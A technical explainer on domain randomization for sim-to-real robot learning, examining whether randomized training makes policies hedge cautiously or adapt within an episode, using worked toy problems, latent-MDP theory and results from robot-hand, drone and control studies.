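# Domain randomization: does it train policies to hedge or to adapt?

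## What is domain randomization, and what could a policy learn from it?

Domain randomization trains a robot's controller in many simulated worlds so that it also works on the real robot. The worlds differ randomly in their physics (such as an object's weight or slipperiness) or their appearance (such as colours, lighting or camera position). The hope is that a controller that can handle all these worlds will handle the real one as just another variation. *Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) calls domain randomization the dominant approach for transferring controllers trained by reinforcement learning from simulation to real robots.

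It is less settled why this works. The controller may have learned one cautious way of acting that is tolerable in every world it trained in. Or it may identify which sort of world it is in during the first moments of a run and act accordingly. Either strategy would produce a robot that copes with an unfamiliar object.

### A hand, a block and an imperfect simulator

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) illustrates all the parts of domain randomization. OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn a block placed on its palm. The hand had to rotate the block to a target orientation, then to another, and so on until it dropped the block.

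They trained the controller in a simulator, a program that uses a model of the hand and the block to compute what happens when the motors push. The controller is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot observes into actions. Here the policy is a neural network. About twelve times a second, it received the positions of the fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed, and output a desired angle for each joint. At every step, the simulator gave a reward equal to the angle by which the block had come closer to its target, plus 5 points for reaching it and minus 20 for a drop. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one continuous run. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights by trial and error to raise the average return.

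That takes far more trial and error than a physical hand could withstand. The OpenAI cluster generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. But the simulator had known inaccuracies. It applied torque directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated the fingers and block as perfectly rigid, though real ones deform slightly. A policy trained there maximizes return in the simulator, errors included, and the training signal doesn't distinguish real regularities from artefacts of the program.

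An early, clear example comes from evolutionary robotics, which breeds controllers by selection over many generations. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved small neural networks to steer a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, around obstacles. In a simulator without noise, one network scored well by circling the room, always turning exactly ninety degrees. But the real Khepera never turns exactly the same way twice, and the network was blind on one side, so the real robot ran into things.

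Adding a lot of noise to the simulation did not solve the problem. Another network, evolved to drive towards a lamp, was trained with twice the noise measured on the real robot and came to depend on the extra noise. It drove forwards only when noise happened to raise the signals from both its light sensors at once. On the real robot, which had less noise, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

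The sim-to-real gap is how much less return a policy earns in the real environment than the best policy for that environment would. Sometimes the gap is a modest drop in performance. In their review of the field, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) consider outright failure more likely. They give the example of friction, which simulators tend to underestimate, so a policy may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

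### The randomized objective

Domain randomization removes the single simulator that a policy could exploit. Write μ for the list of environment parameters (friction, mass, delay and so on) and ρ for the distribution that the designer chooses over them. At the start of each episode the simulator draws a fresh μ from ρ. In the formulation of Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

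$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[G(\pi,\mu)\big],\qquad G(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+r_1+\dots+r_{T-1}\;\big|\;\pi,\mu\big]$$

The sum inside G, on the right, is the return of one episode of T steps, where r_t is the reward at time step t. G averages that return over all the ways an episode can unfold when π acts in an environment with parameters μ. J averages G over the environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning omits only this second average and maximizes G for a single μ.

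The formula scores a policy by its average performance and gives no guarantee for the worst case, so a policy may do badly on a rare kind of block if it does well enough on the common ones. The formula also doesn't specify the inputs to π. Usually the policy does not receive μ. It may be memoryless, using only the current observation, or it may carry information from earlier time steps. Theorists call a problem where the environment is drawn at the start and hidden from the policy a latent Markov decision process, or latent MDP.

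A wider distribution ρ covers larger errors in the simulator, but it makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative, according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For the OpenAI hand, the ranges were moderate for some parameters and wide for others. The simulator scaled the block's dimensions by a factor of 0.95 to 1.05, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, masses by 0.5 to 1.5, and joint damping by 0.3 to 3.

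Those are physical quantities, and surveys such as *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) separate this dynamics randomization from visual randomization, which varies textures, lighting and camera positions. The OpenAI system used the two to train different networks. The control policy received no images. A second network, trained separately on rendered pictures with random cameras, lights and materials, estimated the block's position and orientation and passed the estimate to the policy. The control policy therefore could not learn anything from random colours. This separation also helps the argument, because friction, unlike colour, affects how a hand should turn a block.

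How often the simulator redraws a parameter is just as important. Most work draws once per episode, which has practical reasons but, according to Muratore and colleagues, lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing at every step makes the returns vary wildly and can produce nonsense. For example, a stack of cubes whose sizes change from one instant to the next will move by itself. If a quantity stays fixed for a whole episode, a policy can find it out early and use it later. Sensor noise is redrawn at each step, so the policy can only tolerate it. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore gave their policy a memory, using an LSTM (a network with an internal state that persists from step to step), because the first moments of contact could reveal how heavy the object is or how fast the index finger can move.

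### Where the method came from

The idea is older than deep learning. Two years after the Khepera experiments, Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed that a simulator could be crude as long as controllers could not rely on its crude parts. He divided a simulation into a "base set" of aspects that correspond to something real, and aspects that exist only because the program needs some value there. The base set should vary a little from trial to trial, so that a successful controller tolerates inevitable modelling errors. The other aspects should vary so much that a successful controller has to ignore them. He insisted on variation between trials because a controller can learn to use noise that is present in every trial, as the lamp-seeking network had.

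In one of his tests, a Khepera robot had to drive down the stem of a T-maze, pass a light shining from the left or the right, and turn towards that side at the junction. His "minimal simulation" replaced the maze with two endless corridors. After the virtual robot had driven some distance along the first, the program moved it to the second and rotated it by ninety degrees. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. It also varied the width of the corridors between 13 and 23 cm. The evolved controllers worked in the real maze.

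Jakobi wanted controllers to find strategies that worked regardless of the case, rather than handle each case separately. But one of the quantities he randomized was the side on which the light appeared, which the controller had to detect, remember, and act on at the junction. So one of the founding experiments on ignoring variation also required the controller to find out one small thing during each trial.

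The method returned with deep networks, first for vision. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a policy to fly a small quadrotor through corridors using only rendered images with random textures, lighting and furniture. The policy then flew through real buildings, with some collisions. They attribute this result to representations that are invariant to surface appearance. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues used the same method to train networks that locate objects in images. Researchers then began to randomize physics. Antonova and colleagues randomized friction and delay to train a memoryless policy for a Baxter robot to pivot an object held in its gripper. Peng and colleagues, who describe that work as the closest to their own, randomized the dynamics of a pushing task and gave the policy a memory.

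### What random blocks can teach a hand

In the hand example, the policy is not given the block's size or friction. Training across many such blocks can affect the policy in three different ways.

The simplest thing a policy could learn is invariance, which means ignoring a parameter because the right action does not depend on it. Muratore and colleagues give the example of an idealized rolling ball, whose mass does not affect how it rolls. Similarly, suppose the block rests securely in the hand's cupped palm and a finger only has to nudge it. Within some range of friction, the same nudge works whether the block is slippery or rough. A policy that ignores friction here loses nothing, because even an oracle policy, which is told the true parameters, would act the same way.

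If the fingers now pinch the block and spin it, they need a firm grip and a slow turn when the block is slippery, but could use a light grip and a quick turn when it is rough. A policy that always grips firmly and turns slowly will rarely drop a block, but it will waste time on every rough one. This policy is hedging, which means using one compromise strategy for all environments without finding out which one is present. Hedging looks much like invariance because the behaviour is the same for every block, but here an oracle would do better, and the size of its advantage measures how much performance the policy loses by compromising.

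The remaining possibility is in-context adaptation. If the block slides further than it should when the hand starts the pinch, the hand grips harder for the rest of the episode. If the block holds, the hand speeds up instead. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but the policy updates the information it carries in a recurrent state or a record of recent observations.

A policy's reactions are easy to mistake for adaptation. A memoryless policy responds when a block slips because its current observation includes the block's new position, but it retains nothing from one slip that could improve its response to the next. Jakobi points out that engineers have long relied on this kind of feedback to compensate for errors in a model. Such feedback alone may account for much of a policy's robustness.

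When the block is between the fingertips, the distance between them gives its width, so even a policy without memory can adjust to the block's size. But a policy can infer friction only from how the block moves under a given push. The OpenAI policy received positions without velocities, so it needed more than one observation to infer friction.

A single policy can ignore one parameter, hedge against a second and adapt to a third. It can also move from hedging to adapting during a task. Before the hand first touches the block, the policy has no evidence about friction, so it must start with a grip that suits both slippery and rough blocks. It can specialize only after contact. In that sense, every adapting policy starts by hedging. How long it hedges varies, and some tasks end before it can adapt.

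### Conflicting accounts

Researchers describe the outcome in nearly opposite terms. Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to sprint, and in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* they write of domain randomization that "the learned behavior is conservative". They reason that running on ice calls for different movements from running on grass, and a policy with a single behaviour for all parameters has no way to tell them apart. More recent descriptions agree. *Phys2Real* and *Poke and Strike* (2025) describe averaged or average behaviour, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on very different dynamics may act cautiously even on the robot that the nominal model describes.

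By contrast, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report "clear signs of emergent meta-learning at test time" in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI's successor to the block-turning work, meaning that the policy learns about its environment while it runs, even though its weights are fixed. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) make a similar claim for walking robots in *LocoFormer*, that wide randomization together with a long memory leads to adaptation that nobody programmed in.

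Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Margolis and colleagues also randomized friction, mass and motor strength for their own controller, but added a module that infers such properties from the last 15 observations. They use "domain randomization" only for the version without such a mechanism. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, between policies that perform well under every condition and adaptive policies that infer the current one. Under that usage, randomization produces hedging almost by definition. But OpenAI's claim is about a policy with general-purpose memory and no identification module, trained only to maximize return across randomized environments. Whether that is enough for a policy to learn to adapt is an empirical question.

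Success rates alone don't show whether a policy has learned to hedge or to adapt. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on simulation software, compares two policies for balancing an inverted pendulum on a quadrotor, one trained with fixed parameters and one with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10 per cent. Over 1,000 randomized test episodes, the fixed-parameter policy scored about 440 on average and the randomized policy about 643. The paper describes the randomized policy as having learned "more conservatively" because it scored lower during training, about 398 against 428. That inference is weak, since the randomized policy was also training on a harder set of problems. Its higher test score is what one would expect from either a well-chosen compromise or a policy that senses the mass of its pendulum and corrects for it.

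Distinguishing hedging from adaptation requires looking at how the policy behaves within an episode. When two blocks differ only in a hidden parameter, does the policy start to handle them differently because of what has happened since it first touched them? If so, how close does that bring it to a policy that was given the parameter's value from the start?

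## When does the training objective favour caution, and when does it favour finding out?

The objective J measures average return, with no separate term for caution or adaptation. Whether a policy gets a higher return by compromising or by changing its behaviour depends on the task and on what the policy can observe and remember. This dependence is easy to see in small problems, where the best policy is simple enough to work out by hand.

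### Acting on a belief

Chen, Hu and colleagues, in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2021), model domain randomization as a latent Markov decision process (MDP). An ordinary MDP consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the best policy for a single MDP doesn't need to use earlier states or actions. In a latent MDP, several MDPs share the same states and actions, and the policy doesn't observe which one it is in.

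The optimal policy of a latent MDP generally depends on the history of the episode, because earlier events can provide information about the dynamics that the current state does not. For example, a block may lie in the same position whether or not it slipped earlier, but a slip is evidence of low friction.

Everything in the history that bears on the hidden environment fits into a belief, which assigns a probability to each candidate environment. Before the first action, the belief b equals the training distribution ρ. After taking action a in state s, the policy observes an outcome o (the next state, and the reward if the policy receives it). Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

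$$b'(\mu)=\frac{b(\mu)\,P_\mu(o\mid s,a)}{\sum_{\nu} b(\nu)\,P_\nu(o\mid s,a)}$$

P_μ(o | s, a) is the probability of that outcome in environment μ. An outcome that is equally likely in every environment leaves the belief as it was. The highest average return that any policy can collect in the last n steps is then

$$V_n(s,b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_\mu b(\mu)\,r_\mu(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(s',b')\big]\Big],\qquad V_0=0$$

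The sum over μ is the action's immediate reward, averaged over the belief. The expectation is the reward the policy can collect afterwards, which is larger when the outcome reduces uncertainty about the environment, because the policy can then choose later actions that suit it. An optimal policy therefore gives up reward for information only if it expects to recover that reward before the episode ends. This is the Bayes-adaptive view, and it needs no curiosity bonus.

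Computing the belief requires a model of every candidate environment, which a policy trained by trial and error doesn't have. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes the usual substitute, an "agent state" that the policy updates from the state's previous value, the last action and the newest observation. Examples include the internal state of an LSTM and a window of recent observations. A policy loses nothing by using an agent state in place of the whole history if that state is enough to predict both the next reward and its own next value. The belief meets both conditions, but a fixed-length window may not, because old evidence drops out of it.

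### Ten steps in one of two environments

Suppose two environments are equally likely. In environment 1, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. In environment 2, these payoffs are swapped. A cautious action C earns 0.7 in both. The episode lasts 10 steps, and the observation looks the same throughout. The policy receives an action's payoff only after taking the action, so it needs memory to use that information.

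A memoryless policy has to choose in the same way at every step. A and B each earn 0.5 on average, as does any mixture of the two, so the policy does best by choosing C all ten times, for a return of 7. The best policy for a known environment never chooses C.

A policy with memory can try A once. In environment 1 it earns 1, keeps using A and finishes with 10. In environment 2 it earns nothing, switches to B for the remaining nine steps and finishes with 9. The average is 9.5, the best any policy can do without being told which environment it is in. Playing C first would only delay the trial and lower the average by 0.3 per step.

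The oracle policy earns 10. The share of the oracle's advantage recovered puts these returns on a common scale. It is the policy's gain over the best memoryless policy, divided by the oracle's gain over the same baseline:

$$\frac{9.5-7}{10-7}\approx 0.83$$

A share of 0 means the policy does no better than the best compromise, and a share of 1 means it does as well as it would if it knew the environment.

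Small changes to the rules can reverse the result. Suppose that a wrong action ends the episode, as dropping the block did for the OpenAI hand. Trying A now earns 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so 5 on average. The best policy plays C at every step, even if its memory is perfect. Longer episodes do not help, because over n steps trying A earns 0.5n on average and playing C earns 0.7n. When a mistake loses only one step's reward, trying A earns n − 0.5 on average, which is more than 0.7n whenever at least two steps remain.

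Suppose that C reveals the environment, perhaps because a moderate squeeze lets the hand sense how slippery the block is. The best policy then earns 0.7 on the first step and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 9.7. It could earn the same total even where wrong actions are fatal. Anyone who saw only the first step would mistake this policy for one that hedges.

| Version of the task | Best memoryless policy | Best policy with memory | Oracle policy | Share recovered |
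|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong action costs one step | 7 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.83 |
| A wrong action ends the episode | 7 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| The cautious action reveals the environment | 7 | 9.7 | 10 | 0.90 |
| The episode lasts one step | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| The cautious action earns 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 0 |

Outcomes on a real robot are noisier than this. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2, B does the reverse, and C still gives 0.7. A single reward from A raises the belief in environment 1 from 0.5 to only 0.9. A policy that tries A once, then commits to A if it was rewarded and to B if it wasn't, will pick the right action nine times out of ten. It averages 0.82 per step over the remaining nine steps, for a total of 0.5 + 9 × 0.82 = 7.88. The oracle earns 9, so the share recovered is 0.44. A policy that kept updating its belief could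 recover more.

So adaptation improves on hedging only if the policy has a memory, or something that does the same job. Outcomes must also differ between environments, mistakes must be recoverable, and enough of the episode must remain after the trial. The best actions must differ by enough to be worth telling apart. If C earns 0.95 per step, a trial in a ten-step episode only matches choosing C throughout. In the case of invariance, where A is the best action in both environments, the oracle has no advantage and the share is undefined.

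Whether a low share indicates poor training therefore depends on what the task allows. If a wrong action ends the episode and the policy has no other way to identify the environment, the best possible share is 0.

### Adapting without memory

A memoryless policy can still adapt if the environment stores the information the policy would otherwise need to remember. In *Learning a System-ID Embedding Space for Domain Specialization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Preiss, Hausman and Sukhatme (2018) describe a point mass that a policy has to push to the origin. The simulator multiplies each push by a hidden gain, which may be positive or negative. They write that a domain randomization policy "cannot possibly perform well" there because the sign is unknown. They mean a "blind" policy, which receives the current state but not the gain.

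A version in one dimension shows that this claim needs a qualification. Let the state be a position x, let the next position be x' = x + g·a, and let the hidden gain g be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The cost at each step is the square of the new position. A linear memoryless rule a = −k·x multiplies x by 1 − k if g is +1 and by 1 + k if g is −1. The average cost after one step is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-k)^2+(1+k)^2\big]x^2=(1+k^2)\,x^2$$

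This is smallest at k = 0, so the best linear rule is to do nothing. The same holds over longer episodes, because any nonzero k hurts performance in one environment more than it helps in the other.

A nonlinear rule that uses only the current position can do much better if every episode starts at x = 1. At exactly that position, it pushes by −0.1 to test the sign of g. The mass moves to 0.9 if g is +1 and to 1.1 if g is −1, so its position now records the result. The rule then applies a = −x below 1 and a = x above 1, which brings the mass to 0 on the second step and keeps it there. Over ten steps, the total cost averages 1.01, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

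This works only because the starting position is known. If episodes started anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, a position of 0.9 could be either the starting point or the result of a push. Sensor noise would also make this harder, because the first push would have to be large enough to detect, and a push of size e raises the average cost of the first step to 1 + e².

The ten-step task changes in a similar way if the current observation includes the last payoff. A memoryless policy can then start with A, repeat A after a payoff of 1, and play C after any other payoff. It earns 10 in environment 1 and 6.3 in environment 2, an average of 8.15. This raises the baseline for the share recovered from 7 to at least 8.15, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing what the memoryless policy observes.

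### Why random actions can help

A policy without memory can also gain from acting at random. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), which include latent MDPs. Their example has two states that look the same. In one, action A earns a reward R and moves to the other state, while action B loses R and stays put. In the other state, A and B swap roles.

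A policy that always plays A earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. Choosing between A and B by a fair coin toss earns 0 on average. Alternating between A and B makes at most one mistake and then earns R at every step, but the policy has to keep track of which action comes next, which Singh and colleagues count as memory. With R = 1 and ten steps, the constant policy earns at best −8, the coin toss averages 0, alternation earns at least 8, and a policy that observes the state earns 10.

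The constant policy does so badly because it repeats its mistake whenever the observation repeats, while a policy that randomizes can escape. In a similar example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, an agent moves through places that look alike. The best memoryless policy goes east with a probability of about 0.6 and west with about 0.4 wherever the surroundings look like a hall. But Sinha and Mahajan explain that a policy that remembers everything gains nothing from randomizing, since some fixed plan does at least as well as any mixture of plans.

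The hidden state in these examples changes during the episode, whereas in domain randomization the hidden parameters normally stay fixed. An experiment in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to that. The policy sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its category. It loses 1 point for each wrong answer and sees the same picture again until it gets it right. A policy trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, chose one label per picture and repeated it at every later step if it was wrong. On new pictures it scored lower than a variant that guessed at random after its first failure and one that tried the labels in order of confidence. All three had performed equally well in training.

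Suppose only two labels are plausible for a picture, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The best policy with memory tries the likelier label first and then the other, and loses 0.2 points on average. A policy that always gives the likelier label never finishes in a fifth of the episodes. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. In this example, it chooses them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and loses 0.8 points on average. Choosing them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 would lose 1 point on average, because the policy would take longer to reach the unlikely label when it is right.

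The picture determines the label in this task, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. The policy is uncertain because its training pictures don't determine how every new picture should be labelled. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. Each test episode is like a draw from all the environments consistent with the training data, and the policy isn't told which one it is in.

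They illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map or look through the windows of one enclosure after another. Looking succeeds 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, looking is better whenever the robot's map reading succeeds less than 95 per cent of the time.

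A policy trained in a small number of randomized simulations is in a similar position. If it can recognize each simulation and has learned what to do there, training doesn't reward it for searching, even though it has never seen the real environment. Ghosh and colleagues write that domain randomization introduces partial observability, which may explain why it generalizes well, but they caution that this partial observability may not be the same as the uncertainty that comes from limited training data.

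According to *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016), computing the best random policy is NP-hard, although such policies come close to the optimum in many domains. Researchers still work on memoryless policies for robots. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) proposes a method that uses the simulator's full state during training to find a policy that acts on partial observations.

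### How the loss grows with the length of the episode

Chen and colleagues asked how much return a policy must lose in general because it doesn't know its environment. They consider M environments that share states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition probabilities, and they assume the real environment is one of them. An episode lasts H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. The policy sees the full state and can use the whole history. Chen and colleagues then bound the sim-to-real gap of the policy with the highest average return over the M environments, all equally likely.

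The main assumption is that mistakes are recoverable. In each environment, for any two states, some policy must be able to get from one to the other within D steps on average, where D is called the diameter. If D is bounded, the policy may lose time getting back from a bad move, but the move can't ruin the rest of the episode.

Suppose also that the environments are clearly separated. For every pair, there is at least one state and action after which the probabilities of the next state differ by a total of at least δ. With S the number of states, the gap is then at most of the order of

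$$\frac{D\,M^3\,\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}$$

The episode length H appears only inside logarithms in the bound on total loss, so the bound on the loss per step shrinks almost in proportion to 1/H as episodes get longer. This is consistent with a policy that spends a limited time learning about its environment and then acts nearly as well as the oracle.

If some environments are almost alike, telling them apart may take longer than the episode lasts. The bound on the loss is then on the order of D√(M³H log(MH)). Making the episode a hundred times longer raises √H tenfold, so the loss per step still falls to roughly a tenth. Growth with √H is unavoidable, because for any policy with memory there is a set of M environments with bounded diameter in which the loss is at least on the order of √(DMH).

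Without the diameter assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H. Chen and colleagues give an example that resembles the version of the ten-step task where a wrong action is fatal. The policy first chooses one of M actions. Only one leads to a state where the reward is 1 forever, and the others lead to states where it is 0 forever. Nothing indicates which action is right, so the policy chooses wrongly with probability 1 − 1/M and can't repair the mistake.

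For their proof, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that is easier to analyse than the optimal one, whose behaviour they do not work out. The constructed policy picks two candidate environments, finds the state and action where they differ most, then goes to that state and tries the action many times. It drops the candidate that fits the outcomes less well and repeats this until one is left. For the rest of the episode, it follows the best policy for the remaining candidate.

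Suppose that this constructed policy loses at most C in every environment. The optimal policy has at least as high an average return, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss can be negative, so even if all of it fell on one environment 𝓜, it could not exceed M times C:

$$\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Gap}(\mathcal M)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Gap}(\mathcal M_i)\;\le\;C\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Gap}(\mathcal M)\le M\,C$$

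When the candidate environments are almost alike, the constructed policy picks the one where the highest average reward is possible and follows the best policy for it, without trying to identify the true environment. It drops that candidate only when the observed transitions differ from the predictions by more than chance would explain. Until then, its average reward is close to what was predicted, so it loses little even if the candidate is wrong. Adaptation therefore doesn't require an accurate estimate of friction, since a robot hand can keep using a grip as long as it works as expected.

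Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to infinitely many environments, which covers parameters such as friction that vary continuously. The extension assumes that the policy's return varies smoothly among environments close to the real one, and the bound gets worse as the simulator draws such environments less often. In a further example, with 405 environments and episodes of 100 steps, one action gives a reward of 0.5 everywhere. Another gives less than 0.25 in every environment except one, where it gives 1. Trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in each of 404 environments, over 101 in total, whereas discovering the exception gains at most 50 in a single environment. The optimal policy therefore never tries the second action, and if the real environment is the exception, it gets a return of 50 when 100 was possible. Memory doesn't help here, because the objective averages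 over all the environments and searching for the exception would lower that average.

These theorems bound return and do not directly describe behaviour. But if every policy that ignores its history loses return in proportion to H on some task, and the optimal policy loses only on the order of √H, the optimal policy must use its history. The training objective favours adaptation for such tasks.

The theorems don't show that any particular robot's episodes are long enough. With M = 100 and δ = 0.1, the factor M³/δ⁴ in the bound for separated environments is ten billion. A policy can't lose more than H, so even without D, the logarithms and the constants, the bound is uninformative for episodes shorter than ten billion steps, which is about 26 years at the OpenAI hand's twelve actions per second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on M and δ may not be tight. Fickinger, Bendahi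 and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, report a slightly tighter version and still criticize how fast it grows with the number of simulators.

The analysis also assumes a perfect optimizer that finds the best history-dependent policy. Actual training could produce a compromise policy even where the optimal policy adapts. Ghosh and colleagues note that learning the exact optimum is intractable in all but the simplest problems. Experiments would have to measure how close trained networks come to it.

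### One fixed gain for every system

Control theorists have analysed domain randomization for controllers that have no memory at all. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise. The controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K, the gain. The cost C(K, θ) is the long-run average of the squared state and input when the system has parameters θ. Domain randomization picks a single gain for a whole distribution 𝒟 of systems:

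$$K_{\mathrm{DR}}=\arg\min_K\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal D}\,[\,C(K,\theta)\,]$$

A fixed gain responds to a given state the same way at step 1 and step 1,000. Because it is linear, it also can't use the trick of the small first push, so it can only hedge.

The hedge can look very cautious, even though the objective is only an average. If the gain K fails to stabilize a system, the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite. If K fails on any set of systems with probability above zero, the average cost is infinite too. So the best gain has to stabilize practically every system in the distribution, including unlikely ones.

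Fujinami and colleagues give an example with a single state variable. Without control, the real system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step. If the designer estimates this multiplier as 1.01, the best gain for that estimate is −0.0424. With that gain, the real state still grows by about 0.8% per step. If the designer only knows that the multiplier is between 0.3 and 1.8 and designs for 1.8, the resulting gain stabilizes the system across the whole range. With wider ranges, there may be no gain that works for every case. For example, no fixed gain stabilizes x' = x + g·a for both signs of g.

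For this approach to work well, learning about the real system has to happen before training. Fujinami and colleagues first run N experiments on the real system, estimate its parameters, and randomize only over values that are plausible given the data. This range shrinks as N grows, and they prove that the excess cost falls in proportion to 1/N, which is the best possible rate. In a numerical test on a system with three state variables, domain randomization needed fewer experiments to stabilize the system than a controller designed as if the estimate were exact. It also improved faster with more data than a controller designed for the worst case.

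Fickinger and colleagues apply the same idea to simulators in general. They fit the randomization distribution to data recorded from the real system and prove that it converges on the true parameters if, among other conditions, the data are enough to identify them. Once the distribution is that narrow, a policy has little left to adapt to. But this only helps with quantities that stay the same from one episode to the next. If a hand picks up a different block every time, data from earlier blocks don't determine how slippery the next one is.

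### What cautious behaviour is evidence of

A policy that plays C ten times may be maximizing average return, even if it looks risk-averse or badly trained. C is the best choice for a policy with no memory. It is also the best choice for a policy with perfect memory if a wrong action ends the episode and nothing else reveals which environment the policy is in. The policy that tries A and then specializes is also maximizing average return. Hedging and adapting policies can therefore have identical objectives and differ only in what they can remember or what they can find out about their environment.

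Comparing a policy's actions with the best actions in each environment doesn't settle the question either. C is the wrong action in both environment 1 and environment 2, but it is still the best choice for a policy that can't find out which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal policy under uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment. They also show that a policy can be optimal in many of the candidates and still do badly on average.

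Caution can come from the objective itself. EPOpt, for example, which Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed in 2016, trains a policy on the fraction of sampled environments where it scores worst.

Telling these explanations apart requires changing the task and checking whether the behaviour changes. If the payoff of C drops from 0.7 to 0.4 in the version where a wrong action is fatal, a policy that maximizes average return should now gamble on A. Half of its episodes would earn nothing, but it would average 5 per episode, against 4 for C. A policy that avoids bad outcomes should stay with C.

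In the original version, where a mistake wastes one step, trying A first earns 10 or 9 and playing C throughout earns 7, so the trial is better even in the worst case. If a policy with a working memory still plays C ten times, even a preference for safety can't explain it, and its training has probably failed to find the better strategy.

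## What does randomizing colours, lighting and cameras teach?

If the simulator randomizes a block's colour independently of its weight and friction, colour carries no information about the right action, and a robot hand should turn a red block exactly as it turns a blue one. A policy trained with randomized colours, textures and lighting therefore usually does best when its actions don't change with them.

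Randomizing appearance separately from physics can hurt a policy's performance outside the simulator. A wet plate, for example, is both shiny and slippery. If the simulator draws gloss and friction independently, the policy learns to ignore gloss, a useful clue to how slippery a real plate is.

Camera position works differently. Moving the camera doesn't change what the hand should do, but it changes where everything appears in the picture. Take a simplified camera at horizontal position c that looks straight ahead at an object at position x and distance z. With focal length f, the object appears in the image at

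$$u=\frac{f\,(x-c)}{z}$$

A network that assumes c = 0 will misplace the object by 1 cm if the camera has moved by 1 cm. But suppose the image also shows a landmark at the same distance, such as the robot's base, whose position x₀ never changes. It appears at u₀ = f(x₀ − c)/z, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$x=x_0+\frac{z\,(u-u_0)}{f}$$

A network can handle a moving camera by measuring where objects are relative to landmarks, because the camera's position then cancels out. This takes only one image and no memory. The network can't ignore the camera the way it ignores colour, though, because it has to find the landmark in every image.

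Changing the table's height changes the right action, since a robot has to reach lower for a cup on a lower table. A policy without memory can get this right only if the current observation shows the height.

### Early results with randomized pictures

Sadeghi and Levine's quadrotor policy had no memory. It divided a single image into a 41 by 41 grid and predicted how well the drone would avoid collisions by flying towards each cell. It was trained in nine randomized synthetic hallways. In two university buildings, the real drone flew about 27 and 14 metres between collisions, compared with 12 and 8 for a network that only predicted whether the next metre was free. Both networks had learned from randomized images, so this comparison measures the benefit of reinforcement learning and gives little evidence about randomization.

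To isolate the effect of randomization, Sadeghi and Levine compared how well networks marked free space in 620 real photographs of hallways. A network trained on randomized images did better than one trained on the same nine hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also did better than a network trained on a realistic reconstruction of one of the photographed buildings.

They conclude that the networks trained with fixed textures had not learned features invariant to texture and colour. They also offer a second explanation, that wide variation makes it more likely that something in the training set resembles the real world. A network could do well on real hallways because it ignores texture or because it has seen similar textures, and accuracy on photographs doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The drone flew into a reflective glass door, which had never appeared in the simulator.

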